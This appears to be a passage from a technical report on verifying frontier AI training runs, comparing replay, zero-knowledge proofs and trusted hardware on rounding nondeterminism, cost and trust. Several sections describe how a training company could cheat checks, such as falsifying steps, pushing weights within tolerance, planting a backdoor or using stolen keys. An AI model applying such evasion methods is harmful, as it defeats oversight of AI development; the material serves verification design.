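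With one step in ten checked, training took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than ordinary private training on language tasks. Training entirely inside the enclave would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. The models had at most a few hundred million weights, and training changed only small adapters.

The enclave's speed limits how many steps it can check. If it takes eight or nine times as long as the GPU to run a step, checking one step in ten keeps it busy 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When Ge and colleagues raised the rate to 15 per cent, training of the larger models had to wait for the enclave, and the overhead reached 30 per cent. Their enclave had 64 processor cores and served a single GPU. With the same slowdown, checking a tenth of the steps in a run on 16,384 GPUs would require about 14,000 such machines, and checking one step in 1,000 would require about 140.

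If one step in ten is checked, a trainer that falsifies 50 steps has a 99.5 per cent chance of being caught. Ge and colleagues rely on incentives to deter smaller numbers of false steps. In their tests, falsifying fewer than 50 steps barely improved the models, so a company that wants a better product has little reason to cheat. But they also calculate that false steps aimed at one person's data could, in the worst case, increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds. A state that wanted to slip in a small amount of forbidden training would similarly have a reason to falsify only a few steps.

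### When the Prover owns the building

Every design in this section depends on nobody extracting the secrets stored in the hardware, and researchers have already defeated current products with attacks that need physical access to the machine. A cloud customer may accept that risk, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its business if it were caught attacking its customers. In verification, the Prover is the suspected cheat, and it owns the building, chooses the staff and can work on a machine unobserved for months. One successful attack could also cast doubt on every other report. With a stolen signing key, the Prover could produce valid signatures for training that never took place, until the manufacturer discovered the theft and revoked the key.

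The protections can fail in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a series of flaws in SGX, an older Intel system, as a warning that such hardware is hard to secure. It adds that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes insecure, the owner has to replace the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders have had limited opportunity to look for flaws.

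*AViD Workshop 2026* says the usual protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, and recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. It also says attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own. Measurements from outside, such as power use, may be harder to manipulate.

Until someone builds chips specifically for verification, a realistic goal may be to make tampering leave traces rather than to make it impossible, an approach that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from nuclear inspections. Enclaves that only recompute samples, as in AFTune, make this easier because the Verifier does not need to trust the GPUs. For a run the size of Llama's, with one step in 1,000 checked, inspectors might have to seal and revisit about 140 machines. If the training itself ran in confidential mode, they would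 have to seal and revisit all 2,048 GPU servers.

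## Which route survives floating-point nondeterminism?

Seals guard against a Prover that tampers with its machines, but they don't prevent rounding differences, which can leave two runs by an honest Prover with different weights. Replay is affected most because it compares numbers. It would be much stronger if training had bit-exact determinism, meaning that repeating a computation gives the same result down to the last bit.

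### Three numbers, two answers

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but the order still matters. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order gives about 23.3828144. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.3828125. These sums differ by only about two millionths, but in a 16-bit format the first rounds up to 23.390625 and the second rounds down to 23.375, which makes the difference about 8,000 times as large.

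Developers train large models mostly in formats of 16 bits or fewer. The usual choice, BF16, covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant digits.

### Where a real run varies

A single output of a matrix multiplication can be the sum of more than 16,000 products. A GPU splits this sum among many small units and then combines their partial results. The software also chooses between several kernels, programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this choice can depend on the size of the matrices, the hardware and even timing tests, and that different kernels add in different orders.

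Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, distinguishes computations whose order of additions changes only with the set-up from those whose order can change on every run. Most kernels give the same answer whenever the set-up is the same. The exceptions use atomic additions, in which parallel threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order depends on memory delays and other uncontrolled conditions.

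Attention kernels often use atomic additions, especially in the backward pass, where many parts of the computation contribute to the same gradient. *DASH* (2026) reports that gradients from nondeterministic attention kernels differed by about 10⁻⁴ between runs, while deterministic kernels produced identical gradients.

Communication between chips adds more variation. When chips combine their gradients, the communication library picks an order of addition that suits the message size, the number of chips and the network. A job that restarts on fewer machines after a failure may therefore add the gradients in a different order. Low precision increases the variation. When Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-weight model across four GPUs instead of two, the change altered 18 times as many next-token predictions in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16.

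Different chip models produce different results even when they run the same software, because their circuits group the products differently and they use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three Nvidia models with the same random seed and got accuracies of 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 per cent. Variation between chips of the same model is much less of a problem. Cankaya got identical inference results from A100s in two companies' clouds.

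Even a perfectly fixed order would not prevent silent hardware faults like those in Meta's run.

### From the last digit to a different model

A rounding difference in one gradient slightly changes a weight, which then affects every later step. If the gap between two runs grew by a hypothetical 1 per cent per step, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

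Srivastava and colleagues found that the distance between models trained on different GPUs kept growing during training. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), runs that differ only by small numerical differences end with meaningfully different models. Starting each segment from its checkpoint keeps the drift small during replay but does not remove it.

### What a tolerance lets through

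The simplest remedy is to set a tolerance for mismatches, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The Prover can then keep its fastest kernels, and the Verifier can use different chips if the tolerance allows for them. This may be enough to verify a cap on compute, because a segment that conceals a lot of extra training should differ from the replay by far more than rounding can explain.

Small deliberate changes are harder to catch. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent of the distance that the weights travel in a segment. A Prover could push the weights by almost that much, in a direction of its choice, in every segment. Each replay would pass, because it would start from a checkpoint that already contained the earlier pushes. Over 12,000 segments, the pushes could add up to 120 segments' worth of movement. Honest rounding errors of the same size would mostly cancel if their directions were random,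 and would add up to only about one segment's worth. (Later training might undo part of the change in either case.)

A tighter tolerance leaves less room for cheating but makes an honest Prover more likely to fail, particularly if the Verifier uses another kind of chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a trainer can plant one with only a few examples. They do not measure how large a backdoor would fit within a given tolerance. Still, a Verifier concerned about small amounts of forbidden data has good reason to want an exact match.

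### Recording the rounding decisions

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues showed how two parties with different GPUs could get exactly the same weights. Both compute each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and then round it to 32 bits. Their results differ only in the last few bits before rounding, so the rounded values nearly always match. They can differ when a result is close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down.

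The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions. Near a midpoint, the log entry specifies whether the auditor should round up or down. Elsewhere, the entry marks the trainer's decision as one to ignore, because copying it could move a correct value to the wrong neighbour.

The auditor retrains the model using this log, hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and compares the root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, a search down the tree finds the first mismatched checkpoint, which takes about 14 comparisons for 12,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

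The researchers tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU models. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

With five log entries packed into each byte, the log took 105 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2. Compression reduced these to 96 MB and 20 MB. A strict version of Jia and colleagues' method would require saving GPT-2's weights at every step, which takes 2.78 GB per step. The auditor needed few of the log entries because it made only about 20 to 25 corrections per step.

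The method is a poor fit for frontier training. The log grows with the number of values the layers produce, so a full-sized step of Llama 3.1 405B would need a log on the order of 100 TB. AI chips are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. The researchers left training across many GPUs to future work.

The log also gives the Prover a little freedom. If n values lie close enough to a midpoint, the Prover can choose among 2ⁿ combinations of rounding decisions and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues point out that every such model still comes from the declared data and settings, so the Prover cannot use this freedom to add a backdoor of its choice. They do not establish exactly what the Prover could achieve with it.

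### Fixing the order of addition

Newer systems make the chips add in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large mixture-of-experts models, describes deterministic kernels for everything from pre-training through inference. In the backward pass of attention, each processing unit adds to its own buffer, and a later step combines the buffers in a fixed order. The software also fixes the order in which tokens reach the experts. DeepSeek describes the performance overhead as "minimal" but gives no figure for training as a whole.

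For a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that determinism made each step 1.6 per cent longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096, and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. Most of this came from the backward pass of attention, which can take 23 to 82 per cent longer in deterministic mode. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8 per cent and communication almost nothing. Rhyner and colleagues list a similar figure, 2 per cent, for Megatron Core, a training library whose deterministic mode repeats a run in the same configuration.

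Unlike Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, these tests divided the weights among the chips but did not split the computation within each layer. When layers are split, the chips in a server must add their partial results together at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fastest method of adding them was not deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The two deterministic settings they tried reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 per cent. In Llama's run, the results for one sequence of 8,192 tokens would make a message of about 268 MB if the chips combined them all at once, so the fastest method would probably have been nondeterministic there too.

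A loss of bandwidth slows training by a smaller percentage, because the chips can compute while data are moving. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the better setting might add 6 to 10 per cent to the time per step, or very little if most of the communication overlaps with computation. They have not tested this on a full training job. They also propose a custom communication kernel that would keep the fixed order at full speed.

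Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published some of the best-known work on deterministic kernels, but its results concern inference. With its kernels, a model gives the same reply whatever other requests the chip is processing. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that they reduce throughput by about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication alone. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a loss of about 61.5 per cent for serving a whole model, Qwen3-8B. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut that loss to about 34 per cent. During inference, the batch size keeps changing because requests arrive unpredictably. A training run can avoid much of this slowdown because its batch sizes are set in advance.

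Developers also have commercial reasons to want determinism. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. If the two programs round differently, they are in effect using slightly different models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this by adding numbers in a fixed tree, so the result does not depend on how many chips share a layer. Exact repetition also helps engineers find bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares production training runs bit by bit to locate software errors and hardware glitches.

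### The same bits on different chips

Fixing the order of operations is enough to match the Prover's results if the Verifier uses the same model of chip and copies the original arrangement. Matching them across different kinds of hardware is harder.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have made an entire pre-training run exactly reproducible. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. Anyone can replay one of the run's 80,957 steps on an Nvidia GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and check that the result is identical. A single device can replay a step by working through each GPU's share in turn and adding the gradients in the original order.

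To make this possible, the team imposed the same order of addition and the same rounding rules on every kind of chip. Each random number depended only on the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and the order of the data did not depend on the number of machines. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team checked each restart by comparing hashes for the repeated steps.

Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, even though it used 8-bit integers for most matrix multiplications. With BF16 on one server, the reproducible kernels were 12.2 times slower. Hashing the model's full state added six seconds per step, although the team expects to remove nearly all of that by hashing on the GPU.

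Rhyner and colleagues instead rely on the fact that a sum without any rounding is the same in every order. MXFP4 numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold the sum of their products exactly. This was true of 99.2 per cent of the matrix outputs they examined. Their software identifies the outputs it can guarantee are exact and recomputes the others with slower, exact arithmetic. It uses exact kernels throughout for attention and for nearly all weight gradients.

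In 200-step tests of a 4-bit training method on an 8-billion-weight model, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical training states. At the larger input sizes, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, but was still faster than in BF16. The tests were short, and the method depends on training in 4-bit numbers, but it matches results across manufacturers with much less overhead than Gensyn's method.

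### Can one loose part spoil the result?

When verifiers compare hashes, a single nondeterministic kernel can make every honest replay fail, because the hashes must match exactly. Allowing a tolerance avoids this problem. Donaghy and colleagues accept that one irreproducible operation anywhere in the training process breaks the chain. Such operations are easy to overlook. Cankaya, for example, found atomic additions in parts of the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program.

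Cankaya ran standard inference software, without special settings, on models from several developers. Repeated runs gave identical results except for some models with weights compressed to integers. He traced these failures to kernels that used atomic additions, and in one model, switching to a different kernel fixed this. FlashAttention-3 also has a deterministic option. Cankaya tested only inference, but DeepSeek's kernels and Gensyn's complete run suggest that developers can find and replace nondeterministic operations in training too.

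The Verifier may not need the Prover's chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round at every step. For one attention block, it matched all 71 million values he compared. If a result's rounding matches only one combination of chip, software and batch size, that helps to confirm that the Prover declared them correctly. Extending the program to training would mean adding the backward pass and the sums between chips.

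Hardware faults are harder to eliminate. If the 100 to 1,000 silent errors expected in a run of Llama's size were spread at random, they would affect about 1 to 8 per cent of its 12,000 segments. An audit of 459 segments would then find roughly 4 to 37 mismatches in an honest run. A check with a tolerance might accept the smallest mismatches, but an exact check would flag any that changed the final weights.

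Exact replay makes mismatches easier to investigate. If two independent replays agree with each other but not with the record, rounding cannot explain the mismatch, and the record contains either a fault or a false statement. The Verifier would still need a way to tell the two apart.

### Which arithmetic does a proof cover?

Most zero-knowledge systems avoid floating-point rounding by using fixed-point arithmetic (scaled whole numbers), so even a sound proof describes a different computation from the one the GPU ran.

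The Prover has to show where a particular set of weights came from. If it trains in BF16 and proves the same steps in fixed-point arithmetic, the two calculations will end with different weights and therefore different hashes. The Prover could use the fixed-point weights as its model, but then it would have to do all its training in that arithmetic. Otherwise the Verifier would have to accept that the two models are close enough, which reintroduces a tolerance.

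Training with integers would narrow the gap. Most of the matrix multiplications in Gensyn's run used 8-bit integers with exact 32-bit totals, but normalisation, the optimiser and much of attention still used floating point. The model's loss also drifted about 0.2 from a BF16 version's, a noticeable difference when the final loss was about 2.6.

The alternative is to prove the floating-point computation itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would split each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, then use constraints to check that the chip aligned, added and rounded them correctly. They estimate 30 to 50 constraints for a BF16 multiplication and 40 to 60 for adding the result to an FP32 total. A fixed-point multiplication and addition together need about two, plus some work to keep the numbers in range.

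The constraints must also match the chip's real behaviour. The estimate assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest value after every addition. According to Cankaya, the matrix units in an A100 instead line up eight products with the running total, cut off the digits that don't fit, and add what remains as integers. A proof based on the simpler rule would sometimes reject an honest result. Each chip design needs its own rules, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem. Judging by Cankaya's program, engineers can probably write such rules for current Nvidia chips, and handling eight products together might reduce the number of constraints.

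This design still needs determinism, because when the Prover re-runs a challenged step, it must reproduce the hashes it published during training. The overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent therefore applies to this kind of proof as well as to exact replay.

### Trusted execution has nothing to reproduce

Trusted execution avoids the problem because nobody has to compare two runs. The attested program hashes the weights it produced, regardless of the order in which the chips added numbers. The developer can use its fastest kernels, and a restart on a different number of GPUs does not invalidate the record.

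With attestation, the Verifier loses an independent check later on. Suppose someone extracts a signing key two years after a run, and the Verifier begins to doubt the old attestations. If the training was nondeterministic, there is no exact result to reproduce, and the Verifier can at best replay saved segments with a tolerance. The attestation also can't expose a silent hardware fault, because the chip would sign the wrong result too. A Prover could keep exact replay available by using deterministic kernels and saving its data and checkpoints, but it would then take on the overhead of determinism that attestation otherwise avoids.

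Small enclaves that recompute samples, as in AFTune, compare their results with a GPU's, so they still need either a tolerance or arithmetic that gives identical results on both kinds of hardware.

| Route | What has to agree | Cost of handling rounding | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a tolerance | The weights, approximately | None during training | Small deliberate changes can pass |
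| Replay with rounding logs | Every bit, on different GPU models | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for small models, plus large logs | Untested across many GPUs |
| Replay with deterministic kernels | Every bit, on the same chip model and arrangement | 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s; possibly more when chips share a layer | Hardware faults cause mismatches |
| Replay on different hardware | Every bit, on any supported chip | 11.8–60.5% in 4-bit training (Rhyner and colleagues); 5.2–6.8 times the training time (Donaghy and colleagues) | Hardware faults cause mismatches |
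| Zero-knowledge proof in fixed-point arithmetic | A whole-number version of the training | Little in the proof, but the real training must use the same arithmetic | Otherwise the proved weights differ from the real ones |
| Zero-knowledge proof in native arithmetic | The GPU's own rounding | An estimated 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, plus deterministic kernels | Each chip design needs its own rules |
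| Trusted execution | Nothing | None | No exact check later unless the run was also deterministic |

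## What would each route cost on a frontier-scale run?

Besides deterministic kernels, the costs of verification include storing checkpoints, replaying segments, generating proofs or buying suitable chips, depending on the route. Each route also divides these costs differently between the Prover and the Verifier.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10²⁵ operations. At the speed Meta reported, that takes 67 days on 16,384 H100s, or 26 million GPU-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a budget of $100 million for such a run, which is within the published estimates of $60 million to $120 million. On that budget, 1 per cent of the training computation costs $1 million.

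### Replay

If the Verifier replays 459 randomly drawn segments, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching a Prover that falsified 1 per cent of the run's segments. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments of 120 steps, replaying 459 of them repeats 4.6 per cent of the training computation and costs $4.6 million. If it is divided into 100,000 segments of 12 steps, replaying 459 repeats 0.46 per cent and costs $460,000.

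The Verifier does the replay, and under a treaty it would probably need a trusted cluster. Each copy of the model took up 128 H100s in Meta's run. Six such groups, or 768 H100s, could replay the 4.6 per cent in about 66 days, just fast enough to keep pace with the training. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the 768 H100s would cost $23 million, though the Verifier could reuse them for later audits. If the Verifier drew its segments only after the run had ended, it would wait about 66 days for a result, or three days with a cluster as large as Meta's.

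Shorter segments reduce the replay but require more checkpoints. To resume training exactly, a checkpoint needs, for each weight, the four-byte copy that the optimiser updates and AdamW's two four-byte averages. It can omit the two-byte copy that the chips compute with, because they can recreate it from the four-byte one. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of 405 billion weights takes 4.9 TB. The Prover would have to store 49 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) for 10,000 segments and 486 PB for 100,000.

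Baker and colleagues judge that storing data for verification adds little cost. This is true of the training text, which takes only about 62 TB at four bytes per token, but not of full checkpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price 81 TB of fast storage at about $50,000 a year. At that rate, each checkpoint costs $3,000 a year to keep:

| Segments in the run | Steps per segment | Replaying 459 segments | Checkpoints | Storage for one year | Total |
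|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | $23 million | 10 PB | $6 million | $29 million |
| 4,000 | 300 | $11.5 million | 19 PB | $12 million | $23.5 million |
| 10,000 | 120 | $4.6 million | 49 PB | $30 million | $35 million |
| 100,000 | 12 | $0.5 million | 486 PB | $300 million | $300 million |

The total cost is lowest at around 4,000 segments. If storage were cheaper, the best segment length would be shorter. But the Prover pays for storage and the Verifier pays for replay, so the Prover would want longer segments than the Verifier.

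### Storing fewer checkpoints

The Prover could delete most checkpoints early if the Verifier chose segments to check during the run. With 10,000 segments and a selection each day, the Prover would hold about 150 new checkpoints at a time, or 0.7 PB. If each segment had a 4.6 per cent chance of selection, the Verifier would still have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 false segments. However, it could not check the deleted checkpoints if it became suspicious a year later.

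Another option is to keep fewer checkpoints and recreate the rest. Jin and colleagues allow for this in AFTune, where saving one checkpoint in ten cuts storage tenfold. For Llama, that would leave 4.9 PB of checkpoints. But to check a randomly drawn segment, the Verifier would have to start from the nearest earlier saved checkpoint and replay an average of four and a half extra segments. The total replay would rise from 4.6 to 25 per cent of the run, or to 22 per cent if the Verifier reused replayed segments when draws were close together. The recreated states must also match the published hashes, so this works best with bit-exact determinism.

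Liu and Sharma avoid storing checkpoints for the audit by fingerprinting every update and replaying a few immediately. The largest slowdown they measured, 19 per cent, would add $19 million to Llama's budget if it stayed the same for a model 200 times larger than any they tested.

Loading checkpoints also takes time. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) models the time an audit takes as the start-up time plus, for each check, the time to load a checkpoint, replay the steps and compare the results. For Llama, 459 checkpoints come to 2.2 PB, which would take 62 hours to move at 10 GB a second. Replaying 12-step segments would take only seven hours on a cluster as large as Meta's, so loading would take up most of the time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the data-centre operator sends the entire training transcript to a mutually trusted data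 centre. Sending all 10,000 checkpoints at the same speed would take 56 days, so it makes more sense to send only those that the Verifier draws.

Xia and colleagues also tried to make the sample smaller. They took part of it from steps with unusual changes in loss or unusually large updates, and the rest at random. For the same 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step, this cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates. When updates were skipped instead, the false steps did not stand out, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than with random sampling alone. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false. The Verifier would not know this, and a Prover could falsify the reported losses to make its false steps look normal, so the Verifier should not count on the saving.

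The 4.6 per cent leaves out the work of setting a tolerance, for which the Verifier must first measure how far honest replays differ. Nguyen and colleagues trained a complete reference model to set theirs, so a full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining. *OVIG* excludes this calibration from its 14.3 per cent overhead because it happens only once, before training. A full reference run is not feasible for Llama. The Verifier would have to calibrate on short stretches of training or ask the Prover for exact determinism, and the latter would add perhaps 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the training.

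### Zero-knowledge proofs

Proofs move most of the computation from the Verifier to the Prover. If proving a segment takes 500,000 times its original computation, as estimated in 2025, proving the 459 segments would take about 23,000 times as much computation as the whole run (0.0459 × 500,000). Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce this to 2,300 times. The Prover would need about 4,200 years on Meta's entire cluster in the first case and 420 in the second.

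If the overhead were 100, as the results for inference suggest it might be, proofs for the longer segments would take 4.6 times the run's computation, and the Verifier would wait 308 days for them. With the shorter segments, the Verifier would wait 31 days and the proofs would add 46 per cent to the run's computation, which is still a lot for a developer.

The design that proves sampled entries is, in theory, far cheaper. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2–10 million. Most of this would pay for making training deterministic, and the rest for hashing.

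They estimate the proofs separately, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Type of challenge | Number | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A complete step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total cost is $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of the budget, and the proofs would take 1,024 GPUs about a week. To guard against a wider range of cheating, the Verifier might demand proofs of 500 to 1,000 complete steps, which would cost $7–14 million. Proving 1,000 steps would take the same GPUs almost ten months. If the Verifier only needed to check a compute cap, which is much easier, $15,000–25,000 might be enough.

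These prices are probably too low. Proving a complete step with Llama's full batches would take over 200 times as much work as the estimate assumes, so the ten complete steps alone would cost at least $28 million. The estimate also leaves out the price of the Verifier's network taps, and nobody has built an open design that can hash traffic at the required speed. The GPU rate is a smaller problem. At $2 an hour, the training would cost $53 million instead of $100 million, so the estimate understates the proofs' cost relative to the run by about half.

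The Verifier would need little computing power. The design combines the proofs into a file of about 200 kB, which the Verifier can check without the weights or a large cluster.

### Trusted execution

Trusted execution raises the Prover's costs mainly by slowing training. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 11 to 24 per cent on eight GPUs. The slowdown was 13 per cent for a dense model in 16-bit arithmetic, which would add $13 million and nine days to Llama's run. A 24 per cent slowdown would add $24 million. These estimates assume the slowdown would be no worse across 2,048 servers, but slow transfers between servers might add as much as 60 per cent.

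The Prover may also need new chips. The H100 already has a confidential mode, so Meta's cluster would need replacing only if the Verifier rejected that mode as insecure. At $30,000 each, 16,384 replacements would cost $492 million, almost five times the budget for the run. If the Prover used the new chips continuously for four years, a 67-day run's share of that cost would be about $23 million. Across the whole industry, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

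The Verifier has almost nothing to compute. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, which suggests about 580 in 67 days. If every GPU produced a new report after each interruption, the Verifier would receive about 9.5 million reports, and one processor core checking 1,000 signatures a second would finish in under three hours. The log is also small, at 38 MB for one 32-byte hash per batch over 1.2 million batches. The Verifier's main expenses would be reading the training program beforehand and sending people to inspect the machines.

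### Larger runs

Today's largest known runs use about 10²⁷ operations, 26 times as many as Llama's. If a run of that size were still divided into 10,000 segments, replaying 459 of them would take 4.6×10²⁵ operations, more than all of Llama's training. The Prover could instead divide the run into about 263,000 segments, each the same size as Llama's. Replaying 459 of them would then take no more operations than for Llama, but a dense model with a trillion weights would need 12 TB per checkpoint, or 3,200 PB in all, so the Prover would have to delete checkpoints early.

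Proofs of sampled entries should require less computation relative to training as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the computation in a training step but only doubles the work to check one entry in a matrix product. However, the 1 per cent of entries that the sampling reliably detects would then cover more weights.

None of the three routes has come close to this scale. The largest pre-training run that anyone can replay exactly is Donaghy and colleagues', which used about 4×10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of Llama's total. Its checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, would take up only about 16 TB in total at 12 bytes per weight. Xia and colleagues exactly replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning with small adapters. Proofs of complete training steps have covered models with at most tens of millions of weights, and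 tests of trusted execution have used at most one server.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A checkpoint of a mixture-of-experts model must contain all the model's weights, even though the model uses only some of them for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token. Training such a model on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3×10²⁴ operations, a thirteenth of Llama's total, but each checkpoint would be two and a half times as large. The run would therefore need about 30 times as much storage per operation as Llama's, which favours longer segments between checkpoints.

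Replay with a tolerance also becomes harder, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so honest replays may differ abruptly. DeepSeek has built deterministic kernels for mixture-of-experts models, but none of the replay systems described above has been used to audit the pre-training of a large one.

For proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have outlined the additions needed for mixture-of-experts models but list the problem as open. The Prover would have to commit to each token's route, prove that the model chose the highest-scoring experts, and follow a fixed rule for ties. Each sampled output would also require checks on every expert the token used (eight in Kimi K2). Proving a step would take more work than for a dense model with 32 billion weights, but much less than for one with a trillion.

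Trusted execution is the only route whose slowdown has been measured directly in training, at 11 per cent on eight GPUs. The slowdown might be larger across many servers, because the model's experts exchange many small messages. Even within one server, encryption made short messages between GPUs take about four times as long.

### Reinforcement learning and tool use

In reinforcement learning, the Verifier has to check both how the model produced its attempts and how training on them changed the weights. The Verifier can check the attempts by replay if the Prover logs the random seeds and settings. Checking an attempt should be quicker than generating it, because the Verifier has all the tokens and can process them in one pass. But the weights change with every update, so the Verifier may first have to replay earlier updates to recover the weights that produced the attempt.

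The data are a harder problem, because replay can no longer rely on a data order fixed in advance to protect against cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the Prover did not generate the data in a way that helps it cheat, but this remains a proposal.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an extension of their proofs to reinforcement learning, in which any model that scored the attempts would need its own verified training history. The sketch assumes that the committed model and seed determine every attempt, which is no longer true once the model uses tools. A web page may change before the Verifier checks it, and a program may return a different result when rerun. The Prover would have to log each tool's reply, but neither a replay nor a proof could show that the reply was genuine. A dishonest Prover could therefore invent replies to get forbidden text into the training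 data.

Trusted hardware can record a tool's reply as it arrives, but it cannot verify a tool that runs on an ordinary machine under the Prover's control. Baker and colleagues add that attested software would also have to log what happens inside the cluster, since the cluster may generate training data itself. Asad and Grunseid did not test a reinforcement-learning job, which combines inference and training.

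### Training at several sites

Replay does not depend on where the original chips were, provided that the transcript records the order in which the sites combined their gradients. The system built by Donaghy and colleagues already does this for the servers of a single cluster, but keeping a fixed order slowed the work more as the cluster grew. Compared with standard software, combining gradients between servers took 1.13 times as long on two servers, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six, though six suited their method especially badly. Slow links between cities could increase the delay. If each site trained alone for a while before merging results, the Prover would need a separate chain of checkpoints for each site.

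The sampled-proof design would need taps on long-distance links as well, which other companies may own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how to combine records from several sites with different clocks and operators. With trusted execution, each site could check the others' reports before accepting their gradients, but this is also untested.

### The costs side by side

The table gives the costs for Llama 3.1 405B. Replay and whole-segment proofs use 459 segments. In each pair of figures, the first is for a run of 10,000 segments and the second is for a run of 100,000.

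| Route | Cost to the Prover | Cost to the Verifier | Storage | Delay after the run | Largest demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Storage, plus 1.6–8.2% for determinism if the check is exact | 4.6% or 0.46% of the training computation, plus a trusted cluster | 49 or 486 PB; 0.7 or 7 PB with daily draws | Little if replay keeps pace; otherwise 66 days on 768 H100s for the longer segments | Pre-training with 1.6 billion weights; adapter fine-tuning with 14 billion |
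| Proofs of whole segments, at 500,000 times | 23,000 or 2,300 times the run | Small: checking the proofs | Same as replay | 4,200 or 420 years on Meta's cluster | Complete steps with tens of millions of weights; adapter fine-tuning with 13 billion |
| Proofs of sampled entries (estimates) | 2–10%, plus 0.33% for proofs, which is probably too low | Checking the proofs, plus network taps | 81 TB for the latest 100 steps, plus checkpoints for older ones | About a week on 1,024 GPUs | Not yet built |
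| Trusted execution | 11–24% on eight GPUs, unknown on thousands; $492 million if the chips need replacing | Signature checks, code review and inspections | 38 MB of batch hashes, plus the signed reports | Hours | Eight GPUs, with about 43 billion weights |

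## Whom does each side have to trust?

Even a check that takes little computing is useless if the Verifier can't trust the result, or if the Prover won't allow it because it fears leaking its secrets. Under every method, both sides must rely on things they can't fully check, such as a chip maker, a guard, a program or a mathematical assumption.

### One shared device, or one each

Suppose two rival states want to know whether a replayed segment matches the record. Under mutual trust, one machine does the replay and both states accept the result. The Verifier must trust the machine not to report a false match, and the Prover must trust it not to reveal the weights.

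Under unilateral trust, each state has its own machine, which only that state needs to trust. Both machines run the replay, and the answer counts only if their results match. A rigged machine on one side can block an answer, but it can't make the other side accept a false one.

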